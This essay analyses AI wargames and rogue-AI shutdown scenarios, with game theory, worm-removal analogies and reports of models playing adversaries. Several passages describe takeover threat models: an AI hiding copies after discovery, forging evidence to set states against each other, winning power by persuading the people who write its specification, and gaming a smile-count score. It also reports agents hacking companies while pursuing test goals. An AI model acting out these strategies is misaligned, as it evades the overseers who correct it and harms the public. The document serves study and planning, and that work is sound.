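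Game theorists distinguish two reasons why rivals might race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some recent work treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. In the paper's own model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and the choice depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the cost of an uncontrolled AI and technological uncertainty. The defections in Intelligence Rising fit either dilemma, because a player can make the same move out of greed or fear. But the two motives need different remedies. Verification can reassure a frightened player, while a greedy one will hold back only if it expects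 a penalty.

### How far the rules produce the results

Some of the findings nearly restate the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then found that governments usually lagged. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, partly to surprise the players. Nationalisation was easier in China than in the United States, but facilitators made American teams pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or in the courts. These patterns may be accurate, but the games can't confirm them because the designers built them in.

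Other findings depend more on the players. The most striking is that no team delayed deployment over safety, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and all five conference games were held at effective altruism events, where attendees tend to worry about AI risk. Since even these players didn't delay, it is hard to be confident that executives with shareholders would.

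The end of the game weakens that argument, though. On the last turn, a team that waits gives up its chance of winning, while a team that gambles with humanity's survival doesn't have to live with the result. The runner-up can also attack without facing retaliation, since no time is left. Real leaders expect to live with the consequences. Facilitators could test how much this matters by not telling players which round is the last, or by playing two more rounds after deployment. If attacks became much rarer, the deadline would have been causing many of them.

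The portrayal of China needs similar caution. Players acting as the Chinese government usually took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the US government, and behaved more predictably. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe and Singapore, and eight entirely online. The players were mostly Western and, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, less comfortable playing Chinese actors, so the finding is about how such people imagine the Chinese government.

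CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a wargame in which an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS, an American think tank, ran the game in July 2026, with members of two committees of the House of Representatives playing Washington in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Such an agent probably plays more consistently than a visiting policy student, but past operations probably cannot show what Beijing would do about a decisive AI, which no government has ever faced.

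A game with four teams also leaves out most of the world. In early versions, the designers tried adding actors that neither had advanced AI research nor governed it, but found that they had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) partly supports leaving them out. It describes middle powers as locked out of the latest AI capabilities and unable to break the dominance of the two superpowers, so they must either align with one or coordinate among themselves. A bloc of such states could still affect a crisis, for instance by refusing to back an attack, but the four-team game doesn't include that possibility.

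### A rival about to deploy a decisive AI

Suppose a government learns that its rival will soon, within weeks, deploy an AI that could give the rival lasting military superiority. The rules of Endgame: Singularity include no governments and therefore no rivals. In the closest equivalent the rules allow, the government's intelligence agencies become fully alarmed and all of humanity, including the rival, joins in to destroy the AI. That might happen if everyone believed the AI was out of control, but it won't happen if the rival believes the AI is obedient and about to win the contest for it.

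In Intelligence Rising, the government can hack, steal, bomb, negotiate or hurry its own project. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise gave participants a milder version of this choice, with a year's warning instead of a few weeks. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who expected AGI to bring a lasting first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response than the others did, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. But participants had options short of an attack, such as investing more, relaxing energy regulation and giving American laboratories access to sensitive government data. Most of these would be useless with only a few weeks left, which may be why Intelligence Rising's players turned to force only at the end.

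In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash list the variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely, without using a game. In a passage that the newsletter Import AI quotes, the RAND version of their study finds that an attack is more likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. Two exercises and a theoretical study therefore agree that leaders' beliefs about what advanced AI would bring are a major cause of escalation. The people involved have read many of the same books, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, but others can test the claim by telling different groups of players different things about what AI would bring.

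A rough calculation separates the two fears that a government in this position would have. Let L be the harm it expects if the rival's AI works safely and the rival dominates it, D the harm if the AI escapes control, and s the probability that the AI is safe. An attack does harm W and prevents deployment with probability q. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting if

W < q × [s × L + (1 − s) × D].

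With L at 50, D at 100, s at 80% and q at 50%, the government should attack if the harm it would suffer from war is below 30. Raising s, the chance that the AI is safe, to 95% lowers that threshold only to about 26. If s stays at 80%, a believable promise to respect the loser's independence, which cuts L to 10, lowers the threshold to 14. These numbers are invented and leave out how the winner might retaliate after a failed attack, but they show why safety research alone may not prevent a war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw careful safety work wasted because the state that was behind attacked anyway, to avoid living under its adversary's values.

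The facilitators therefore came to think that a good ending often requires guarantees of autonomy. They admit that such guarantees are hard to enforce, since the winner might break its promise once nobody could stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, so that it can withstand a rival's advance without an all-out race. In the calculation, resilience lowers L without requiring a promise from anyone.

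Another proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), tries to turn the choice back into a threshold. States would disable any rival project that threatened to give one of them a monopoly on power. If every state knows where the threshold is, none should cross it, and no attack should be needed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* compares this to a hyperactive version of nuclear deterrence, with a constant danger of pre-emptive attack.

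Real AI development has no suspicion score on a screen. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, points out that AGI might emerge gradually, without outsiders being able to observe it. A government could then attack a project that was years from success, or wait for a clear sign that never came. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a state might begin with covert sabotage and end up considering a missile strike on a data centre, at the risk of nuclear escalation. Players in the AI Futures exercise have also struck data centres. MAIM requires leaders to recognise a threshold with certainty, but in practice they would be deciding with poor information. Intelligence Rising is the better guide to how such decisions go wrong.

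Since 2025, relations between the United States and China have shown both rivalry and restraint. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which Chinese actors used its Claude Code model. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* considers the campaign a major escalation from earlier misuse of AI. This fits the constant espionage in Intelligence Rising, though the spies used an American model as a tool, and the announcement did not report that they stole its weights. Six months later the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Players of Intelligence Rising who negotiated early did better than those who waited, so the timing is encouraging, although a channel for talks is still far from an agreement that either side could verify.

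CNAS also recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That exercise would benefit from having someone play the AI. A hidden AI that wanted more time could forge evidence that each state was about to deploy, and let them attack each other's data centres while its own machines ran somewhere else. This could not happen in Endgame: Singularity, which has no states to deceive, or in Intelligence Rising, which has no AI actor to deceive them.

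## Whether a discovered AI can be shut down

Endgame: Singularity and the wargames differ most on what happens once humans know that the AI exists. In the computer game, as Libregamewiki describes it, humanity destroys the AI once one group's suspicion reaches 100%. The AI loses even if it has hundreds of sites, some of them on the Moon, and humans don't yet know where any of them are.

According to a participant's account of one run of the AI Futures exercise in Washington, the AI rebelled openly, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. They shut down AI internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers, and the players judged that they had lost.

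The game treats knowing about the AI as the same thing as being able to remove it. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. Investigators can locate every running copy of the AI.
2. Responders can stop copies faster than the AI makes or moves them.
3. The owners of the machines comply.
4. The cost of the shutdown is bearable.

If all four are true, discovery ends or nearly ends the threat. A stored copy of the weights does nothing until someone runs it, but a forgotten disk could still cause trouble a year later. The Washington players apparently got the owners to comply and accepted the consequences. They judged that they lost because they were too slow and missed a few machines.

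### The Conficker worm

Nobody has yet had to remove a rogue AI from the world's computers, but people have spent decades removing worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied the cleanup of Conficker, one of the largest worms, in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. Two months later, a third of machines still lacked the fix.

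Every day, the infected machines checked a new list of web addresses for instructions. A coalition of companies, researchers and internet registries formed in early 2009 to register or block those addresses before the worm's makers could use them. The coalition made small mistakes twice in March, which let the makers reach some of the machines and upgrade the worm. Otherwise, the coalition mostly cut the machines off from the worm's makers, who eventually gave up.

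Removing the worm went much worse. Six years later, Conficker was still on nearly a million machines. The defenders could still track most of them, because the machines regularly contacted servers that the defenders ran at the blocked addresses. An internet address identifies the provider rather than a particular computer, but the provider can usually find the customer. The cleanup failed mainly because too few people acted. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers thought a worm no one controlled wasn't worth the trouble. National centres that helped owners clean their machines had no visible effect on the rate of cleanup, although staff in Germany pointed out that much of the country's response came before its centre opened. The worm seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP computers.

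The worm is harder to locate in factories and power plants, where many machines have no connection to the outside. Carhart and Hoff (2026) report in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* that Conficker is still spreading in such networks, often unnoticed until a company installs detection tools for the first time. Other worms are usually present too, and Carhart's *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that 10 to 70 different worms are commonly found at one site.

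The owners of these machines often can't just switch them off. A control computer may run day and night, the manufacturer's contract may forbid changes to it, and the plant may stop for maintenance only once or twice a year. Even after the worm is removed, a technician's laptop or a USB stick can bring it back. Carhart and Hoff warn that a badly planned cleanup can do more harm than the infection. One of the three strategies they offer is to leave the worm in place, record that decision and monitor the worm.

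Like Conficker, the PlugX worm kept spreading with nobody in charge of it. According to SecurityWeek, researchers who took over an abandoned control address for PlugX estimated from internet addresses that it had infected about 2.5 million machines in more than 170 countries.

### Why a large AI model differs from a worm

Conficker survives partly because an infected office computer still works, so its owner has no reason to look for the worm. A large AI model needs scarce and expensive processors, and a company that has lost the use of them is likely to notice. The old computers in a refinery couldn't run such a model. Searchers would therefore have far fewer machines to check. Internet providers would also be less inclined to ignore the problem after an attack that had killed people.

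In other ways, Conficker was easier to remove than a rogue AI would be. Asghari and colleagues chose the worm because its makers had abandoned it, so the figures reflected the cleanup rather than a fight between attackers and defenders. A rogue AI might be watching the search, and it could move a copy before anyone reached it, or persuade or pay someone to keep one.

A copy that isn't running is even harder to find, because it uses no processors and sends no messages. The 119-gigabyte model from the replication experiments would fit on a cheap portable drive. Once somebody has copied the weights outside the developer's systems, deleting every copy is probably impossible. Keeping the files away from suitable hardware is more realistic and might be enough for the largest models, but it would work much less well for models small enough to run on household devices.

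### How many surviving copies are too many

Suppose there are a million servers and 1,000 of them hold a running copy of the AI. Switching off every server would stop every copy. If responders instead switched off only the servers flagged by a test that recognises 99% of the affected servers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, they would switch off about 11,000, at a small fraction of the cost, but leave ten copies running.

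Whether ten copies matter depends on speed. Let b be the average rate at which each copy makes another, and d the rate at which searchers remove each copy. If the copies behave independently and the rates stay constant, the chance that k surviving copies eventually die out is

(d ÷ b)ᵏ if b is greater than d, and 1 otherwise.

If searchers take ten days on average to remove a copy, and each copy needs 20 days to make another, the AI will die out however many copies the first sweep missed. If each copy needs only five days, the AI has a 50% chance of dying out when one copy survives the sweep, but only about a 0.1% chance when ten do. Responders therefore don't have to find every copy at once if they keep removing copies faster than the AI can replace them, but even a sweep that stops 99% of the copies achieves little if the search then ends.

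Scarce hardware helps the searchers because it lowers b. A patient AI might also choose not to spread during the search. It would then be harder to find, but it would have to get by on very little computing power until the search ended.

Endgame: Singularity includes a race of this kind for most of a run, but the game stops simulating it when suspicion reaches its maximum, just when a real search would become intense.

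### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A developer can very quickly withdraw a model that it hosts itself. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the order, that the company had done so. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn product.

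Anthropic obeyed an order that it publicly opposed. The government was worried about a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered this a minor flaw. According to the think tank CEPA, the White House called the ban a last resort, while Anthropic complained that it had received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. The dispute didn't slow the withdrawal much, because one company under American law controlled the service and knew how to turn it off.

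This is good evidence that the owner of a hosted model will comply, at least in the United States, but it tells us little about an escaped AI. The order covered who could use the models, and cutting off customers doesn't necessarily stop a model from running inside the company. Rogue agents on the developer's own processors might keep running. If someone had already copied the weights to a server abroad, an order to Anthropic would not have affected that copy. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

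The withdrawal was also brief. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government allowed limited access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day, according to the German broadcaster DW. The people cut off by the order included foreign cyber defenders who worked with the United States. Even this small shutdown deprived people who might be needed in a crisis of a tool, and the government found it hard to sustain for a month. A shutdown of all advanced AI would be far more disruptive, though a government that had just seen an AI rebel would have a much better reason to persist.

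### RAND's study of extreme measures

If nobody can locate the copies, responders might try to disable everything the AI could be using. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study by Vermeer (2025), examines three ways of doing this. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It considers only measures that might work globally and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

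| Option | Intended effect | Vermeer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Damage the electronics and power supply that the AI needs | Very uncertain effect, enormous damage to society, risk of nuclear war; may not be viable |
| Global internet shutdown | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies | Unlikely to be complete; would contain the AI but not remove it |
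| Specialised AI tools | Take computing power away from the AI, or find and delete its copies | More promising than the other two, but speculative and possibly hard to control |

The pulse might hurt humans more than the AI. Buildings partly shield the computers inside them, but the electricity grid is more exposed, and people would need power and communications to keep fighting. The pulse would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially if the effect had to be global.

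Shutting down the internet to contain an AI would be hard because the network has few central points of failure and organisations outside the United States run much of it. A capable AI might also find routes that people don't normally use. Even if the shutdown succeeded, the AI would keep running on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

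Cutting connections can also protect what the responders are trying to remove. WannaCry, a worm from 2017, stops spreading from a machine if it can reach a particular web address, which a researcher registered. Carhart and Hoff point out that the worm can't reach that address from isolated industrial networks, so it keeps spreading inside them. Similarly, a program sent out to delete a rogue AI couldn't reach machines that were offline, so the order of the measures matters. In Vermeer's example of a combined strategy, responders deploy the AI tools before they restrict the internet.

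The most effective of those tools would probably be what Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", which would break into affected machines and delete the rogue copies. To keep up with a rogue AI, it might need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it too. But governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power. Vermeer thinks this advantage might outweigh the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control. That seems plausible if the response begins before the rogue AI has acquired much hardware.

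Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should therefore concentrate on prevention and on coordinating their plans before a crisis. This pessimism is justified for the case the study examines, but that case is narrow. The study deliberately excludes local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter the AI or bargain with it. Vermeer expects local measures to be the better choice when authorities know where the AI is. Players of Robot Insurgency, the exercise by Smith and colleagues, asked for one such measure, the power to carry out targeted shutdowns.

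How much disruption a shutdown causes depends largely on how well investigators can locate the AI. If they know which buildings it is in, they may need to take only a few data centres offline for a few weeks. If they don't, the remaining options damage the whole society and still might not work.

The study shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the RAND players' pessimism, either. Vermeer co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report with three others, and his study starts from much the same premise.

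### Whether the Washington players had really lost

The participants had good reasons for their verdict. A shutdown that takes three months gives an AI more than 2,000 hours to move, and an AI that had planned its revolt could have hidden copies beforehand. Conficker shows how long the last machines can remain infected even when defenders have removal tools and the worm isn't actively resisting removal. People would also have to keep searching for years, with no way to be certain they had finished.

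The players, however, had switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. The participant who described the run lists this among the things that didn't help. It left the hostile AI as the only advanced one in the world and removed the means of building anything like Vermeer's hunter. The decision was still understandable. If the other systems were copies of the same model, or had learned from it, they might have joined the revolt, and the players would have found out in the middle of a crisis. A government could prepare for this by keeping a few systems from different developers disconnected and under guard, and testing them before it needed them, though nobody knows yet whether such tests would be good enough to trust.

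The session ended with the AI in hiding, and the participants predicted the defeat rather than playing out the following year. The account also omits how much computing power the hidden copies had. This matters because a superintelligence that once filled a data centre might run very slowly on a few computers, or not at all. To recover, it would need powerful hardware just after people had unplugged the world's AI servers, which they would have every reason to guard. The participants expected it to succeed, perhaps by hacking or by manipulating people. Defenders could try to counter both methods, for example by guarding the hardware and checking who asks for access to it.

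In another run of the same exercise, an unusually competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. Such a pause mainly requires known companies to stop work in known buildings, which is much easier than searching the world for a copy of an AI that has already escaped.

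## Who plays the AI, and with what goals and abilities

The humans in that run had an advantage because the government that wanted the pause also led the world in AI computing power. In a later run of the AI Futures exercise, China was the only government pushing for a pause, and the AIs won easily. Readers need to know what the AI wanted, how capable it was and whether there was more than one to interpret either result. Designers usually decide these things before play begins, and their choices vary widely.

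Endgame: Singularity has one AI with one goal. The player can't choose another, and no copy of the AI ever disagrees with the rest.

| Game | What the AI wants | What determines its ability | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame: Singularity | Survival, then transcendence | The player's skill and a list of technologies | One |
| The Treacherous Turn | Varies; in the introductory scenario, expressions of human happiness | Stages, specialised "theories" and upgrades | One, run by several players |
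| AI Futures exercise | Decided by dice or drawn from a range of possibilities | A forecast of AI progress and the facilitator's rulings | One participant, who may speak for several factions |
| Robot Insurgency | Unknown | The script | Many agents, treated as one threat |
| Intelligence Rising | Nothing, since nobody plays an AI | The companies' research | None |

### An AI that counts smiles

In the role-playing game The Treacherous Turn, the players together play one misaligned AI. The rulebook's four chapters contain instructions for the players and advice for the game master on portraying the world around the AI. According to the game's website, the introductory scenario, *A Game Called Reality*, is about a game-playing AI that finds itself in an unfamiliar game, which is the real world. It scores points for expressions of human happiness. An early test version put the AI in a nursing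 home, where it could observe a large world outside but not reach it, and the players had to find the internet.

An AI scored by counting residents' smiles is a better account of misalignment than the AI in Endgame: Singularity, which hides because it wants to live. Whoever chose the score presumably wanted happy residents, but the AI could raise it without making anyone happier, by rewarding people for smiling or keeping away visitors who make them cry. The conflict with humans comes from an ordinary task and a careless measure of success, and survival matters to the AI mainly because it can't score points once it is switched off.

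The AI's abilities are uneven by design. It begins in Stage 1, "Confinement", with expertise in certain fields, which the game calls theories. In the introductory scenario these are physical, agentic and epistemic theory, names that suggest skill with objects, other decision-makers and knowledge. The AI lacks digital theory and so is bad with computers, although many of the obstacles it meets are digital. The players may have to get a person to do what the AI can't.

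Real models have also had uneven abilities. The best systems of mid-2025 were much better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves. A game that gives its AI a single intelligence score can't represent such gaps, which often give defenders their best chance.

Players can also upgrade the AI. A companion web tool records the upgrades and tracks the lengthy "computational actions" that players assign to it. The game master uses the same tool to follow game time and background events. The humans carry on with their own business while the AI computes.

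Several players sharing one AI will come up with more ideas than a single player would. However, they have to discuss their schemes aloud, normally within earshot of the game master who plays the humans. A fair game master will pretend not to have heard, but nobody can easily judge whether a deception would have fooled a game master who hadn't heard the plan. The game is therefore better for generating plans than for testing whether people would see through them.

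### How the AI Futures exercise works

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, participants play the AIs as well as the people trying to control them. One session, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, had roles for the US government, China, the leadership of a leading AI company, that company's safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. Each participant acts as their character realistically would, given what that character knows and wants. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides the outcome of contested actions, rolling dice when it is truly uncertain.

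The Montréal version begins in January 2028, nine months later than the original. A leading US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A session runs for three to four hours, which leaves time for at most eight turns, so the story covers between six months and two years.

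Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Participants playing the President and his Chief of Staff sat opposite him, and another represented the entire AI safety community. The AI's abilities, including its ability to train still more powerful systems, grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity if the two conflicted.

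The dice reflect the organisers' view that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system behave as intended. In other sessions, the AI player draws goals that may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two. This is better than a game in which everyone knows from the start that the AI is an enemy, because the other participants have to decide whether to trust a system that may deserve it, and they can do damage by being too suspicious.

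The odds behind the dice are still an assumption, and they strongly affect the results. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over in 60% of the runs in which it appears, and an aligned one never does. If a third of the rolls produce a misaligned AI, it will take over in 20% of all runs. If two thirds do, it will take over in 40%, even with no change in how anyone plays. A count of how often humanity lost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the odds.

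### A pause led by Washington and a pause sought by Beijing

One participant took part in two variants of the exercise and compared them. In the first, "Plan A", the US government led a pause. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was instead the unusually competent one that worried about AI. It found both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, while everyone else behaved roughly as expected.

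The participant attributes the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race, with some risk that the AI would take over. China would probably lose, so it was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed a pause, it had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't fear a takeover. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

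A simple calculation shows which belief matters most. Let t be the chance, in Washington's opinion, that winning the race ends in an AI takeover, and s the share of the benefits that a treaty would give the United States. If a takeover is worth nothing and the treaty prevents it, the United States should prefer the treaty when

s > 1 − t.

If Washington puts the danger, t, at 10%, China must leave the US more than 90% of the benefits, but if it puts t at 60%, more than 40% is enough. So China's best move may have been to convince the Americans that the danger was real, since a government that saw little danger would reject any division of the benefits that China could accept.

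One run of each variant can't establish much. The country seeking the pause changed between the two, but so did some of the people, and the AI's goals may have changed too. An organiser thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly. China also had little time, since this scenario starts only about nine months before superintelligence. With two more years to build chips and alliances, the same Chinese government might have done better.

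In the second run, missile strikes with conventional warheads on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, even more important. If its factories normally add 3% to the world's stock each month and strikes destroy 70% of that stock, a month's production equals 10% of what remains. An attack meant to slow AI development can therefore lead players to compete for the chip factories instead. The participant pointed out that a new kind of AI that ran far more efficiently on a new kind of chip would have the same effect without any strikes.

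The AI in this run wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests worked as intended but didn't catch it, because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. This AI would have avoided such misbehaviour anyway, so it passed honestly. The participant knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion and attributed this to the difficulty of building realistic test environments.

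### Goals that come from instructions

One of the AI's goals in that run was to follow its specification, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The players used OpenAI's published specification as a guide. The AI put principles such as human rights first, then its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. So during a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt.

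Unlike the AI in Endgame: Singularity, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were looking for the solutions to a test. In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of law and ethics, treats such cases as typical. In Desai's view, AI agents don't go rogue; rather, developers give software an objective without specifying the limits, and the software then pursues every available option. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude hacked four companies' systems, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during cybersecurity experiments.

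Desai is mostly concerned with blame, and worries that the word "rogue" suggests the companies could have done little. That is a fair complaint about headlines. But a company can be fully responsible for a system and still lose control of it, and an AI pursuing an assigned goal can do as much harm as one with a goal of its own. Where the goal came from matters more to the people responding. If it came from an instruction, they can look for the person who wrote the instruction and perhaps change it. If it came from training, every copy of the model may share the goal, and rewriting the prompt might not help.

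A good scenario could let players find out which it is. The facilitator would hold a card stating the AI's goal and where it came from, and players who asked for the system prompt or the test instructions would learn something useful.

### Playing something cleverer than the player

Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's, which is the obvious objection to having a human play the AI. A former official can draw on experience to play a President, but nobody has experience of being a superintelligence. Sentient Futures, an animal welfare organisation, adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in 2025, and its report, *AGI animals wargame*, warns that the results were only as good as the participants' ability to model their characters.

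A human player is less capable than the superintelligence they play. Without some correction, the AI would be too weak in the game, and a win for the human side would show very little. Facilitators know this and can compensate by being generous. When the player announces that the AI will hack a bank or win over a general, the facilitator allows it because a superintelligence could surely do that. In the Washington run, the participants even granted the AI a method that none of them could think of.

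A facilitator has some reason to let a clever AI succeed without knowing exactly how it would do so. A beginner can be sure that a chess champion will win without being able to predict a single move, but should be much less sure if the champion starts with only a king and two pawns. Intelligence helps an AI choose among the options its situation allows, and a copy running on three office computers has fewer options than one in a data centre. The facilitator therefore also has to consider what resources the AI has.

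Small changes in the facilitator's generosity also compound over a plan with several steps. If an AI must complete five steps in a row and the facilitator gives each a 50% chance, the plan succeeds about 3% of the time. A facilitator who thinks 90% is fairer for a superintelligence raises that to 59%. The plan is the same in both cases, so the result depends almost entirely on the facilitator's opinion of superintelligence, which the exercise was supposed to help people examine.

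In The Endgame, an exercise by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players, three people played the AI. A game designer who attended a test session in Berkeley writes in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* that the rules put no explicit limit on what a team could do in a turn, so only imagination, character and the game master's discretion restrained them. Participants weren't sure whether the AI team represented a conscious superintelligence or malicious people using powerful models with their restrictions removed. These are different threats, because malicious people have bank accounts and can go to prison.

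As a remedy, the designer proposes limiting every team by its chips, infrastructure, computing power, talent and money. The AI players would begin as spectators and gain abilities as companies released better models, until they became almost unstoppable at about the sixth level. Other players wouldn't know how far the AI had progressed. The resource limits would leave the facilitator much less room to be generous. The levels would help less, because a rule that makes the AI almost unstoppable at the sixth level decides in advance what happens there.

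A commenter suggested having an online audience play the AI together, since a crowd can consider many more options at once than a few people round a table. This would capture one advantage of an AI that runs as thousands of copies. But the crowd's best idea would be no better than what one of its members could think of, and crowds are bad at keeping secrets.

### Letting an AI model take the role

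Today's AI models can already run as many copies at once and work faster than people, so they are an obvious choice to play a rogue AI. Researchers have also tried using them to play human roles.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports the results of a November 2025 wargame in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's prompt set the weight given to different Russian priorities and institutions, and included a penalty for escalation. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged how realistic the model's moves were.

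The model played a coherent opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coastguard ships to block the approach, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. The response split the NATO team between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in public. The model found the allies' disagreements about as well as a human team could have.

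The experts also found this Russia too reasonable. It never made a direct nuclear threat or overreacted, and its ministries cooperated without delays, corruption or confusion. Part of the caution came from the prompt, which rewarded it. The model also made factual mistakes. For example, it cited a convention on safety at sea to justify a kind of exclusion zone that the convention doesn't provide for, until the Latvian attaché objected. ChatGPT 4.0 was already an old model then, and much stronger ones now exist, so these mistakes are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

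Some of these faults would matter less if the model were playing an AI. The model would not need to imitate a leader's temper, and copies of one program might well cooperate more smoothly than Russian ministries. But they would still lose machines and run out of money, and a player that ignores such friction makes the AI look stronger than it is.

A more serious weakness was that the model acted consistently but not always with a clear purpose. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no visible Russian aim. Wolfe recommends giving the AI a defined objective at the start, visible to the game master, and making it record the alternatives it rejected each turn. A rogue AI role would benefit even more from this, because the record would show whether the AI had a workable plan or the facilitator had assumed one.

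Someone still has to write the objective, and that objective may determine the game's outcome. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own agendas, and again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, League and Dawson instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

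An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations, which some analysts attributed to aggressive strategic writing in the models' training data. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may matter more than a model's disposition. They concede that they can't tell the two explanations apart, because they ran each version only a few times and, in particular, because their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Even so, an AI model told to take over the world in a wargame will probably try, and this would reveal little about whether a real system would have that goal.

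A commercial model might also refuse to plan a takeover in detail, just as the first models Hugging Face consulted refused to analyse an attack. If it plays a milder adversary instead, the humans will win too easily and may not realise why.

Other projects use models to play the remaining roles. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each play the company that made them, competing for computing power, money and influence in yearly steps. A model may portray its own maker too favorably. According to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project wants an online version of its exercise in which language models could play the other characters, and hopes that millions of people will eventually play it. This version would not need a facilitator in every session, but the program would have to handle the facilitator's hardest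 task, deciding what a superintelligence can do.

### Takeover by persuasion

In the participant's account of the two pause variants, an AI that was very good at persuasion could take over without being superhuman. Past a certain level of capability, everyone with power needs AI advisers to keep up with rivals who have them, and the AIs can use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. Even a safe AI, one that follows its specification and accepts correction, can become dangerous, because it might influence the people who write the specification to rewrite it to suit the AI's values. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise.

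Two experiments from 2026 help test this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including elite competitive debaters. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who typically had around 10,000 canvassing conversations behind them. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 points more than they did. The AI was also nearly three times as effective at raising real donations.

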